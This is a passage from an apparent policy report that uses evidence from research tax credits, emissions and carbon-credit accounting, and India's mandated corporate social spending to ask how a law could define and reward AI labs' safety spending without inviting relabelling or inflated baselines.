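- work done after a product is ready for sale, which covers debugging
- adapting an existing product to one customer's needs
- copying an existing product
- market research, efficiency surveys and management studies
- routine data collection, and routine testing for quality control

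Changes of style or taste don't count either. A manufacturer that paints its blue widgets several shades of green and asks customers which they prefer is experimenting, but not for a purpose the law supports.

Several of these exclusions would be useful in a definition of safety work. Excluding the cost of debugging and adapting models for customers would stop a lab from claiming for most ordinary product engineering. Excluding routine testing would stop it from claiming for a hacking test that it reruns every night to track progress. But this exclusion would probably also rule out the same test run once before release, because by then the lab knows how to run it and is only inspecting the product. The running costs of misuse classifiers and of monitoring internal agents would be excluded for the same reason. A safety law that copied the routine testing exclusion would need an exception for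 tests that inform decisions about release or safeguards.

The research credit has no general exclusion for work that a law makes necessary. The car maker in the regulation's example could claim the credit even though it was responding to government fuel economy requirements. The government therefore pays part of the cost of obeying its own rules. That may be acceptable when the purpose is to encourage invention, but it is a poor model for a safety credit.

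### China's research threshold

The best evidence on relabelling comes from InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts a company's tax rate once its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies the programme using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011.

Before 2008 the threshold was 5 percent for every company. A reform that year replaced it with three:

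| Annual sales | Research spending needed |
|---|---|
| Under 50 million yuan | 6% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% of sales |
| Over 200 million yuan | 3% of sales |

A company that qualifies pays 15 percent tax on its profits instead of the normal 25 percent. To qualify, it also has to employ enough graduates and research staff, sell enough "high-tech" products, and undergo a special audit.

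The lower rate applies to all of a company's profit, so a small increase in research spending can save a lot of tax. Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million, and research spending of 25 million, or 2.5 percent of sales. Another 5 million would take it to the threshold and cut its tax bill from 25 million yuan to 15 million, ignoring the effect of the extra spending on its profits. If the company spent the 5 million on real research, it would come out 5 million ahead, before any return on the research. If it instead reclassified 5 million of travel and office costs as research, it would keep the full 10 million. An ordinary credit of 20 percent on the extra 5 million would have saved it only 1 million.

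Companies clustered just above the thresholds, a pattern economists call bunching. If the thresholds had no effect, the number of companies would change smoothly as research spending rises. Each size group clustered only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies provided a further check, because they already paid low tax rates before the reform. They did not cluster anywhere then, but they clustered at 3 percent once they lost that advantage.

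Chen and colleagues estimated what companies near the thresholds would have reported without the programme by fitting a curve to companies far enough from the thresholds to be unaffected. In 2011, reported research spending as a share of sales exceeded this estimate by about 25 percent among large companies near the threshold, 17 percent among medium ones and 10 percent among small ones.

Some of the increase came from relabeling other expenses as research. Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, which also include office salaries, equipment and business travel. At each threshold, the other administrative expenses suddenly dropped. For large companies, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. There was no sign that companies had misreported their sales or moved costs from other parts of their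 accounts.

The drop alone doesn't prove relabelling. A company might have cut its office costs to pay for research, or started recording research that it had previously overlooked. The companies that chose to join the programme also differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each company can do more research, relabel other costs, or stay out, and adjusted it until it reproduced the clustering, the drop in expenses and the companies' productivity. In the version that fitted best, relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of all reported research spending, so it probably made up an even larger share of the increase.

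A less expected result of the model is that when relabelling is common, a threshold can produce more real research for the same public money than an ordinary credit. A threshold lets inspectors concentrate on the companies that apply, whereas a credit open to everyone spreads their checks over many companies, so relabelling is less likely to be caught. This advantage would matter much less for frontier AI, since there are few enough labs for an agency to check all of them. A more relevant result for AI is that a larger tax cut or a lower threshold attracted less productive companies with more reason to relabel. A generous safety credit with easy conditions would therefore probably attract companies that do little real safety work.

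Relabelling was visible in China because the tax returns also showed which category the money came from. A law that required labs to report only their total safety spending would hide relabelling. There are too few labs to plot a distribution and look for clusters, but an auditor could check whether a lab's product or capability spending fell by about as much as its safety spending rose.

### Britain's error rates

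China's figures come from a model, but British tax inspectors have examined individual claims. For the tax year 2020–21, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), first estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6 percent of research tax relief. It then examined a random sample of claims from small and medium-sized companies in detail and raised the estimate to 16.7 percent, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Both estimates cover the same year, so the increase came from closer checking rather than a change in companies' behaviour.

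About half of the claims were at least partly wrong. HMRC rejected 25 percent completely because no qualifying research had taken place, and another 19 percent were for real research but were too large. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 percent. Most of the incorrect claims therefore probably came from companies that had misunderstood or stretched the definition.

| Tax year | Error and fraud, share of relief | Amount |
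|---|---|---|
| 2020–21, first estimate | 3.6% | £336 million |
| 2020–21, after random checks | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |
| 2025–26, projection | 5.3% | £475 million |

The figures for 2021–22 and 2022–23 come from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the later ones from HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). In 2023–24, the latest year with a measured rate, error and fraud came to 11.1 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 3.2 percent in the one used mainly by larger companies. The lower rate is probably the better comparison for frontier labs, which are large and employ professional accountants.

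Nobody knows how much Britain lost to error and fraud before the random checks began. Tax Policy Associates' *The UK has lost up to £10bn* (2024) assumed that the rate was zero in 2013–14 and rose steadily until 2020–21. The assumption is reasonable, but no one can test it, because HMRC did not analyse claims systematically in those years.

HMRC attributes the recent improvement to changes in law and in its own work, above all the requirements, introduced in 2023, that companies claim digitally and provide additional information. *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*, by the accountancy firm Cooper Parry, dates the additional information form to August 2023 and says it is meant to ensure enough technical and financial detail from the outset. Because companies often claim long after the year a claim covers, the form could have affected many claims for 2022–23, when the rate fell most sharply.

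Other things changed at about the same time, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the form. HMRC had been assigning many more staff to check claims since 2021–22. The government changed the rates of relief, which altered what a false claim was worth. HMRC also adopted a new method for estimating errors in large companies' claims, so the latest figures aren't fully comparable with the earlier ones.

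The number of claims fell by 26 percent in 2023–24, according to *Penalties for Incorrect R&D Claims*, a guide from Recoup Capital, which advises claimants. The research spending behind the claims fell by only 1 percent, to £46.1 billion, according to RegFollower's summary of the official statistics. The average claim therefore covered about a third more spending than the year before, and most of the claims that disappeared must have been small. Some were probably spurious, but others may have come from honest small companies put off by the paperwork. A frontier lab can easily describe each of its safety projects, so a similar form would do little harm there.

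The problem has persisted despite these changes. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* reports that the official auditor again qualified its opinion on HMRC's accounts because of error and fraud in research relief and child benefit. Safety work is harder to define than research, and the people checking it would have much less experience.

### A 25 percent credit for AI security research

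In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit specifically for safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* is a two-page outline of a 25 percent credit for "AI security research and responsible development", to complement the existing research credit. To claim it, a company would have to meet three conditions:

- It spends more on AI security research than it did the year before.
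- It publishes its findings, with redactions where security requires them.
- It maintains a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document that sets out how it assesses and manages the risks of its models.

The policy would have to cover seven subjects, including risk assessment, security, bias, incident response and human oversight. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

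The outline lists eight areas of qualifying research: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. Some are reasonably clear, such as protection against unauthorised access. Others would cover a lot of product work. Research on "effective human-AI interaction" could include a better screen layout for a programming assistant, and "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values" could include nearly all training from human feedback. Congress would leave the hardest decisions to the Treasury and the IRS, which would administer the credit and could consult other agencies, including the federal standards institute NIST, when they set definitions.

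Americans for Responsible Innovation does not specify whether the credit would apply to all qualifying spending or only to the increase. If a lab's spending rose from $100 million to $140 million, a credit on the increase would be worth $10 million, and a credit on the full amount would be worth $35 million. In its outline, the group calls the baseline a "maintenance of effort provision", which sounds like a condition for receiving the credit on all qualifying spending, but the existing research credit applies only to spending above a base amount.

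If the lab spends the extra $40 million on more researchers and compute for them, it funds new safety work at a cost of $30 million or $5 million after the credit. If it instead relabels $40 million of its existing post-training as alignment research, its tax return looks the same and it gets the same credit. But the lab has spent nothing extra, and the public has paid $10 million or $35 million for no additional safety.

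Real cases would probably fall in between. The table applies the relabelling rate from China and the latest British error rate to the $140 million, assuming that the original $100 million was all genuine.

| What happened | New safety work | Credit on the increase | Credit on all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the increase is new work | $40 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| 6.4% of the total does not qualify, as in Britain | about $31 million | $10 million | $35 million |
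| 24.2% of the total is relabelled, as in China | about $6 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| All of the increase is relabelled | none | $10 million | $35 million |

At the British rate, each dollar of new safety work would cost the public about 32 cents if the credit applied only to the increase in spending. At the Chinese rate, it would cost about $1.60, or about $5.70 if the credit applied to all spending. Neither rate is a forecast for AI labs, but the comparison shows how quickly a credit stops being worthwhile when a modest part of the reported total is false.

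Requiring labs to publish their findings to get the credit would offer some protection. A lab that relabelled its post-training as safety work would have to publish what it learned, and might prefer to give up the credit. But the security exception could cover most of the commercially important details, and a lab can usually find something harmless to publish about a product.

Using the previous year as the baseline also means that once the lab has reached $140 million, it earns nothing more unless it increases its spending again. If the credit applied to all spending, going from $140 million to $141 million would earn just over $35 million, while staying at $140 million would earn nothing. This is another threshold like China's, except that it moves up every year. A lab could also alternate between $100 million and $140 million. Over ten years it would collect the credit five times, for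 a total of $50 million if the credit applied only to the increase, or $175 million if it applied to all spending. A lab that went up to $140 million and stayed there would spend $200 million more on safety over the decade but collect the credit only once. Alternating is awkward if the lab has to expand and shrink real research teams, but easy if it only has to change which work it labels as safety.

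The baseline would hardly constrain a fast-growing company. If a lab's whole budget nearly quadrupled in a year, as Anthropic's compute spending did, while its safety spending rose by 40 percent, the lab would earn the credit even though safety's share of its budget had fallen by almost two thirds.

### Research and harm are different tests

Tax officials check whether work is research, not whether it reduces harm. A lab that tries several training methods to make a model better at breaking into computers meets all five of the OECD's criteria. It would also pass the US tests with little trouble, because it is uncertain which method will work, compares the alternatives, and wants a product that performs better. A lab that runs an established test before each release to see whether its model helps with biological weapons would probably fail the US tests, because it is using a known method to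 inspect a finished product.

A definition of research can therefore exclude routine work from a safety claim, but not capability work. The drafters of a safety law could adapt the US test by requiring a lab to identify, before starting a project, a specific harm, one or more ways of reducing it, and how it would evaluate them. That would exclude a lot of vague relabelling, since few product teams write such a plan. But it would not settle the mixed cases. The lab that trained its model to break into computers could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

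Relabelling would also be harder to detect at an AI lab than it was in China, where companies had mislabelled expenses like office salaries and travel as research. An inspector can question those expenses without knowing much about a company's technology. An AI lab would be relabelling one kind of AI research as another, often done by the same people on the same chips, so an inspector would have to understand the work to tell the two apart.

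Tax credits also rest on the assumption that additional research benefits other people. Chen and colleagues calculated that InnoCom would break even for society if doubling the average company's research made companies 6.9 percent more productive through the spread of knowledge. Many studies have found larger effects, so a research credit can be worth having even if companies abuse it somewhat. To judge whether a safety credit was worth its cost, a government would also have to subtract the harm from any capability spillover.

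## What does emissions accounting show about boundaries and baselines?

Companies have kept accounts of their greenhouse gas emissions for more than twenty years. Most large ones follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards first published in 2001 by two non-profit organisations, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Their experience is useful for a safety share, which is safety spending divided by a total, because it involves similar decisions. Someone has to decide which operations to count before calculating the share, and a government that rewards an increase has to decide how much the company would have spent on safety without the reward.

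### Whose activities belong in the account

A company that follows the Protocol first draws an organisational boundary. According to Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *GHGP Corporate Standard Requirements* (2026), it can base this boundary on ownership or control. Under the equity share approach, a company that owns 40 percent of a factory reports 40 percent of the factory's emissions. Under the control approach, it reports all of the emissions if it controls the factory and none if it doesn't.

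Control can be financial, meaning the power to direct the factory's policies to profit from them, or operational, meaning the authority to decide how the factory runs. Deloitte's *Control Approach* notes that the two often coincide but may differ in companies with complex structures, such as those in oil and gas. A company must apply the approach it chooses throughout the organisation, so it can't use one approach for its clean factories and another for its dirty ones.

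The choice of boundary could change a lab's safety share considerably. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and owns 40 percent of a joint venture that uses another 50 units, all for capability research. If compute is counted by ownership, the lab's safety share is 6 out of 120 units, or 5 percent. If it is counted by control, the share is 4 percent when the lab runs the venture and 6 percent when its partner does. Under the control method, a lab that runs the venture could therefore raise its share by half just by letting its partner take over management. The GHG Protocol (2025) was considering whether to drop some of the three options or require a single one, to make companies easier to compare.

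Within its boundary, a company sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what it emits directly, such as from its own boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. The Corporate Standard requires companies to report at least Scopes 1 and 2, and to report them separately.

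An AI lab has similar layers, but a safety law shouldn't always treat them as the Protocol does.

| Who does the work | Usual place in the lab's emissions account | Better treatment in a safety account |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary the lab controls | Scopes 1 and 2, under the control approach | Include all of its safety and capability work, wherever it is based |
| Cloud provider | Scope 3 | Treat rented chips as the lab's own |
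| Contractors, such as outside red-teamers | Scope 3 | Include what the lab pays, on a separate line |
| Partner lab in a joint project | Depends on ownership or control | Divide the work by an agreed rule that both labs use |
| Customers who run the model | Scope 3 | Leave out, because the lab doesn't choose their projects |

Rented cloud compute matters most, because a lab that rented all its chips would report almost no compute if it had to count only equipment it owned. The lab decides whether a rented chip trains a new model or tests an old one, so the compute belongs in the lab's account. The provider should report only the compute it uses for its own AI research.

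Scope 3 counts some emissions more than once by design. The same tonne from a power station can appear in the power company's scope 1, a factory's scope 2 and the scope 3 of the factory's customers. This does little harm unless someone adds the companies' totals together, because each company has some influence over the tonne. But if a lab pays a smaller lab $1 million for red-teaming and both must meet a spending floor, the law should let only one of them count the money.

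### Electricity by grid and by contract

Since 2015, the Protocol has required companies to report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that supplies the company. The market-based method uses the company's own contracts and purchases.

A company's location-based and market-based emissions figures can differ widely. If it uses 100,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, its location-based figure is 40,000 tonnes. Generators receive a renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity they put into the grid, and the company can buy these certificates. If it buys 90,000, its market-based figure falls to about 4,000 tonnes, even though the same power stations supply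 it as before.

This would be reasonable if buying certificates caused someone to build more wind and solar plants. In 2022 Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues reported very little evidence that it did, because certificates are usually too cheap, and their prices too uncertain, to affect investment. For example, a company on a dirty European grid can buy certificates from Norwegian hydroelectric plants built long ago.

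Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues studied 115 companies whose climate targets the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had approved. From 2015 to 2019, the companies reported a combined 31 percent cut in emissions from purchased energy. The researchers estimated the real cut at about 10 percent, most of it from grids becoming cleaner. The other two thirds of the reported cut came from renewable energy certificates that probably did not reduce emissions, and 89 percent of the companies had used certificates to claim reductions. SBTi's minimum for limiting warming to 1.5°C was 4.2 percentage points a year, or about 17 over the four years. The reported cut was well above that minimum, but the estimated real cut was well below it.

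The 10 percent is an estimate, since nobody can observe what each generator would have built without the certificates. The study treated power purchase agreements as more likely to work. In these agreements, a company commits to buying electricity and certificates from a particular generator for ten years or more, which can help the generator borrow money for a new plant. Companies made little use of them, though their use was growing.

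Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, tested how stricter rules would change the emissions figures of 206 companies. The rules disallowed certificates that failed conditions on the plant's location, its age and the use of a power purchase agreement. The companies' combined emissions cut fell only from 21 to 17 percent, but the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28 to 50 percent.

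A few companies did better under the stricter rules, because they had replaced weak certificates with strong ones since their base year. That is possible only if the base year is recalculated under the stricter rules too. Under a safety law, labs would likewise need to recalculate their base year when the definition changes. Suppose a lab's safety share rose from 4 percent to 5 percent in a year under a strict definition, an increase of a quarter. If the lab had reported 8 percent for the first year under a broad definition and didn't recalculate it, readers would think the lab had cut back.

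### A slow repair

The Protocol's staff began revising the electricity rules in 2022. The draft they released for comment in October 2025 would require large companies to match their certificates to their electricity use hour by hour, so certificates for solar power generated at noon could no longer cover the electricity a data centre uses at midnight. The power would also have to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the company.

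Nearly 1,100 responses arrived from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, especially among companies and industry groups. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62 percent of respondents, so many of the people judging the rule would have to follow it or advise those who did. Some of their objections were still serious, such as the argument that fewer companies would pay for clean power if certificates became harder to use.

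In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board discussed a compromise with two market-based emissions figures. One would reflect the view that purchases help only if they pay for new clean power at the right time and place, and the other the view that a large market that is easy to use brings in more money. According to the minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), an informal poll found a supermajority in favour of developing both, each with its own requirements and permitted claims. The board did not settle whether companies would have to report both.

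The existing rules remain for now. The GHG Protocol (2026) plans to consult on a combined standard with the International Organization for Standardization in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the fourth quarter of 2028. It advises companies that want to start early to report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate actions separately, without subtracting one from another. Other bodies may move sooner. *Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?* (Holder, 2026) reported in November that SBTi guidance on checking 100 percent renewable targets could change how companies present them.

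Repairing this one rule will take six years, and by then companies will have used the current version for thirteen. Thousands of organisations have based targets, contracts and public claims on it, which gives them a reason to resist a stricter rule. A legislature would probably find it easier to widen a narrow definition of safety work later than to remove activities that labs already count.

### Certificates for safety work

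Tax credits gave companies a reason to relabel their own spending. Energy certificates went further by letting them buy the right to claim renewable power that someone else generated. A safety law could create the same problem if it let labs meet a spending floor by buying certificates for safety research done anywhere.

Suppose Gan's hypothetical lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent and can buy certificates for the missing 20 points. Universities and government institutes that already do safety research could sell certificates at almost no extra cost, as the Norwegian dams do. The lab would comply, but if the sellers spent the income on something else, there would be no more safety research than before.

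Grants can have the same weakness. If a lab gives $5 million to a programme that already has all the money it needs, another donor may withdraw. A ten-year commitment to a new research group is more like a power purchase agreement, because the group might not exist without it. A lab should also report grants separately from its own work. Otherwise a reader who sees a safety share of 25 percent can't tell whether the lab has changed how it builds its models.

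### What would have happened otherwise

Carbon credits depend even more on events nobody can observe. A developer earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a project keeps out of the atmosphere or removes from it, and a buyer can use the credit to offset a tonne of its own. In simplified form, the calculation is

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions − leakage.

The baseline is what the developer says would have been emitted without the project. Leakage is harm that moves elsewhere, as when loggers leave a protected forest for the one next to it. Suppose a developer predicts that 1,000 hectares of forest would be lost without the project. With the project, 300 hectares are lost and loggers clear another 100 nearby, so the developer can claim credit for saving 600. If only 400 hectares would have been lost anyway, the project saved nothing, even if the developer measured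 the losses correctly.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) defines additionality as the principle that the activity would not have happened without revenue from the credits. It also warns against double counting, in which more than one party uses the same reduction to meet a goal. Double counting is still a problem. In September 2026 Verra, which runs a major crediting programme, launched a new programme for projects in companies' supply chains. Verra left the rules on sharing claims between companies to a second version, according to National Law Review's *Verra Launches Scope 3 Standard Program* (2026).

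All four ideas apply to safety work. The baseline is the safety work a lab would have done without the law, and only work beyond it is additional. Leakage occurs if a lab under a cap moves capability research to a partner in another country. Double counting occurs if a lab and a foundation share the cost of a project and each claims all of it.

### Forests that were in less danger than claimed

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested the baselines of 27 forest projects in six countries. It compared each site with a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of unprotected areas that had faced similar pressure from deforestation. The researchers chose the weights so that the combination had lost forest at about the same rate as the site before the project began. Any later difference in forest loss was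 the estimated effect of the project.

After West and colleagues dropped poor matches, 26 sites remained, and only six showed evidence of less deforestation than their controls. In the 18 projects for which they could also compare credits, developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, but only 5.5 million, or 6.2 percent, probably corresponded to real reductions. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

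West and colleagues gave three possible reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have honestly but wrongly assumed that alarming past trends would continue. Baselines usually stayed fixed for ten years, even when conditions changed. Some developers may also have exaggerated on purpose, since a higher baseline gave them more credits to sell.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) argued in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* that the study's satellite data missed a lot of deforestation and that many of its control areas were poor matches. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. They also pointed out that West and colleagues had used the number of credits developers expected, which was higher than the number actually issued. One of the critics sat on an advisory group at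 Verra, which had certified the projects, but that doesn't invalidate the criticisms. Correcting only the calculations raised the estimated share of credits backed by real emissions reductions from about 6 to 9.8 percent.

A later synthesis reached almost the same figure. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and found that developers had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported, so about 9 percent of the claimed amount was real. The gap came mainly from the developers' modelling and their choice of comparison areas, which were often at greater risk of deforestation than the project's own forest. The choice of satellite data did not explain the gap.

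The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* reports that four in five of the projects Swinfield and colleagues studied had protected some forest, and that nine projects with many credits were responsible for much of the excess. A safety programme could similarly do useful work and still overstate its benefit tenfold.

The problem extends beyond forests. Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16 percent of the projects' credits represented real reductions. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued.

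| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The 25 percent estimate for avoided deforestation is well above the other two, so the exact figure depends on the projects and methods. West also co-authored this study, so it is not fully independent of his own. Still, all three studies found that most of the credits they examined did not represent real emissions reductions. Outside auditors had checked the projects before the credits were issued, but the rules they applied let developers choose favourable data and assumptions.

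### Baselines for a handful of labs

West and colleagues suggested that developers update a baseline as conditions change in similar unprotected areas, or that a government set one baseline for a whole region, which would leave developers less room to manipulate it. Swinfield and colleagues would go further and certify credits only after an independent comparison had shown what the project achieved.

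The first remedy would hardly work for AI because there are only a few frontier labs, and a national law would cover most of them at once, leaving no similar group of unregulated labs for comparison. An agency could set a common baseline from the industry's figures from before the law, though that would reward labs that already did more than average. Paying after the work is finished is easier to copy. It would let an agency check what a lab had done, but not what it would have done anyway.

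Companies can also mislead by comparing a product with a dirty alternative when cleaner ones are on the market, which can make the emissions the product helps customers avoid look too large. The Stockholm Environment Institute reviewed how six large chemical companies calculate these avoided emissions and found shortcomings at all six, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *SEI varnar för överdriven klimatnytta*.

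A lab could do the same with a new filter. Suppose a model with no safeguards helps with 50 percent of dangerous requests, last year's product helped with 2 percent, and this year's helps with 1 percent. The lab could say that its safeguards prevent 98 percent of harmful answers, but this year's work only halved the number that last year's product gave. A law that rewards improvement should compare each product with the one the lab released before it.

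### Paid to destroy a gas

HFC-23 projects did far better than any other type in the table, yet they are the best-known example of a perverse incentive in carbon markets. Chemical plants produce HFC-23 as waste when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning the gas was cheap, but few plants had a reason to do it unless someone paid them, so the reductions were mostly additional.

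But the payment could be worth so much that producing the waste became profitable. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 30 tonnes of HFC-23, a waste rate of 3 percent. Destroying the HFC-23 earns 351,000 credits, worth about $3.5 million at $10 each. If the plant halved its waste, it would lose half that income. The scheme limited this by capping the waste rate and accepting only existing plants. The European Union stopped allowing these credits in its carbon market in 2013.

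A safety law would create the same incentive if it paid labs for each hazard they removed. A lab could train a model carelessly, find 200 dangerous behaviours and collect a reward for fixing them, while a more careful lab would have little to fix. A 25 percent tax credit carries less of this risk because the lab still pays three quarters of the repair cost, and so loses money on every hazard it creates.

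A spending floor is riskier because the lab has to spend the money on something. If repairs count, a lab that creates more problems can fill its quota with work it needs to do before selling the model. Regulators could reduce this risk by excluding repairs of faults that the lab's carelessness caused, but they would then have to decide what counts as careless.

### Two tests at once

The European Union's taxonomy, a 2020 law that defines environmentally sustainable activities, is stricter about side effects than a carbon credit. An activity must make a "substantial contribution" to at least one of six environmental objectives, such as limiting climate change or protecting water, and "do no significant harm" to the others. A hydroelectric dam with very low emissions can pass the first test but fail the second if it badly damages the river, no matter how much carbon it saves.

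A safety law could pair the tests similarly. To qualify, a project would have to substantially reduce a named severe harm without significantly increasing another, including through capability spillover. OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher might pass the first test but would have trouble passing the second. A hacking evaluation run in a poorly sealed sandbox would fail the second test until the lab sealed the sandbox properly.

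Regulators would judge mixed projects less harshly than under Larsen and Dean's rule, which allows no capability gain. Training a programming agent to admit its failures could qualify even if the agent also completed a few more tasks. The project would not qualify if the same training made the agent much better at breaking into computers. This standard suits a spending floor or a tax credit because it keeps useful mixed research but excludes the most dangerous kind.

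Under a cap, small effects could add up. If the law ignored any capability gain below 2 percent, a lab could run 20 projects that each raised capability by 1 percent and make its models about 22 percent more capable. A regulator would need to apply the second test to each of a lab's safety projects and to all of them together.

The taxonomy can set numerical limits because many environmental harms have physical units. A hydroelectric plant, for example, can pass the climate test by keeping its lifetime emissions below 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. There is no comparable unit for "significant" capability spillover, so officials would have to use benchmark scores or expert judgement.

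### No tonne of safety

A safety law can't simply copy emissions accounting, mainly because safety work has no common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a car in Texas or a steelworks in India, and scientists can express other gases as an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Companies can therefore add up emissions from very different sources and, in principle, cancel a tonne emitted in one place with a tonne saved in another.

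Safety work has no common unit of measurement, as carbon markets do. Nobody knows how many hours of red-teaming are worth one discovery in interpretability, or whether better filters against biological weapons make up for weaker monitoring of a lab's own agents. Even with a common unit and satellite checks on forests, carbon markets overstated some benefits about tenfold. A law should therefore not let a lab offset a shortfall in one area of safety with extra work in another.

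An emissions account estimates the harm itself, while a safety share measures the effort to prevent harm. A company that halves its direct emissions puts half as much gas into the air, but a lab that doubles its safety share may reduce the risk a lot, a little or not at all.

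## What happens when a law sets a minimum share of spending?

India and the United States set minimum levels of spending in other fields, and economists have measured how companies responded. India requires larger companies to spend 2 percent of their profits on social causes. The United States requires health insurers to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. In both countries, companies below the minimum raised their spending. But some Indian companies that were already above it cut back, and American insurers appear to have reached their minimum mainly by paying more in medical claims, without lowering premiums.

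### India's 2 percent rule

Section 135 of India's Companies Act of 2013 took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. It covered any company with net profits above 50 million rupees (about $770,000), sales above 10 billion rupees, or net worth above 5 billion rupees. Each company had to set up a board committee on social responsibility, publish a policy, and spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the previous three years on the activities in that policy.

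*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) describes the Indian government's list of qualifying activities as very broad. It included education, health, the environment, the arts, gender equality, and technology incubators at government academic institutions. Companies could not count anything they would have done in the normal course of business, spending that benefited their employees or a political party, or spending outside India.

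The exclusion of normal business works because most of the listed causes have little to do with what the companies sell. A steelmaker's spending on a village school is easy to distinguish from its spending on making steel. A lab's safety work is much harder to separate from its business, because testing and correcting models is part of making them. If a law excluded everything a lab does in the normal course of business, it might leave little except grants. If it didn't, officials would have to fall back on the incremental cost test.

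Only the 2 percent requirement was flexible. A company that spent less had to explain why, and risked a penalty only if it gave no acceptable explanation. The penalty was 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each day after that, or less than $6,000 for a full year, though it also applied to the officers responsible. Among 53 of the largest companies, about a third spent the full 2 percent in the first year. Nearly all the others gave an explanation, often an unconvincing one. Some said the rule was new, or that they had not had time to find worthy causes.

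### When the floor becomes a ceiling

Even this lenient rule increased spending. Dharmapala and Khanna compared companies covered by the law with those that were not, using data on nearly 4,000 firms from 2012 to 2015. The share of companies with any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points more in the covered group. Most companies did not have to disclose this spending before the law, and the study treated missing figures as zero, so some of the increase may be spending that companies were already doing but had not reported.

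The figures for the largest 100 companies are more reliable, because India's securities regulator had made them disclose their social spending a year earlier. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete data for 55 profitable companies in this group.

| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 to 2015 | Total spending, 2014 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% of profit | 45 | 0.8% to 1.5% | 14.1 to 22.6 billion rupees |
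| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% to 2.2% | 16.4 to 13.0 billion rupees |

The ten companies that already met the target had accounted for more than half of total spending. They cut their spending by 3.4 billion rupees, which offset 40 percent of the 8.5 billion that the other companies added. In 2014 the companies' spending shares had varied widely, but a year later many were at almost exactly 2 percent. Chinese manufacturers had also clustered at their research thresholds, but in India some companies raised their spending to reach 2 percent while others cut theirs toward it.

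Unusually high or low figures often move back towards the average by themselves, so Dharmapala and Khanna checked whether that could explain the pattern. The typical company had spent about 1 percent of its profit in 2014. If companies had been returning to that level, those spending between 1 and 2 percent should have cut their spending, but they raised it by an average of 0.4 percentage points. The evidence is still thin, because it covers ten high spenders over two years and there were no large companies outside the law to compare them with.

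One possible explanation is that companies had spent more than their competitors to show that they were unusually responsible. Suppose good companies spend 4 percent and the rest spend nothing. Once the law makes the rest spend 2 percent, a good company might have to spend 8 percent to stand out as much as before, and may decide that isn't worth it. Companies may also have taken the official figure as normal. After the United States limited tax deductions for executive salaries to $1 million in 1993, some companies that had been paying less raised their chief executives' salaries to $1 million.

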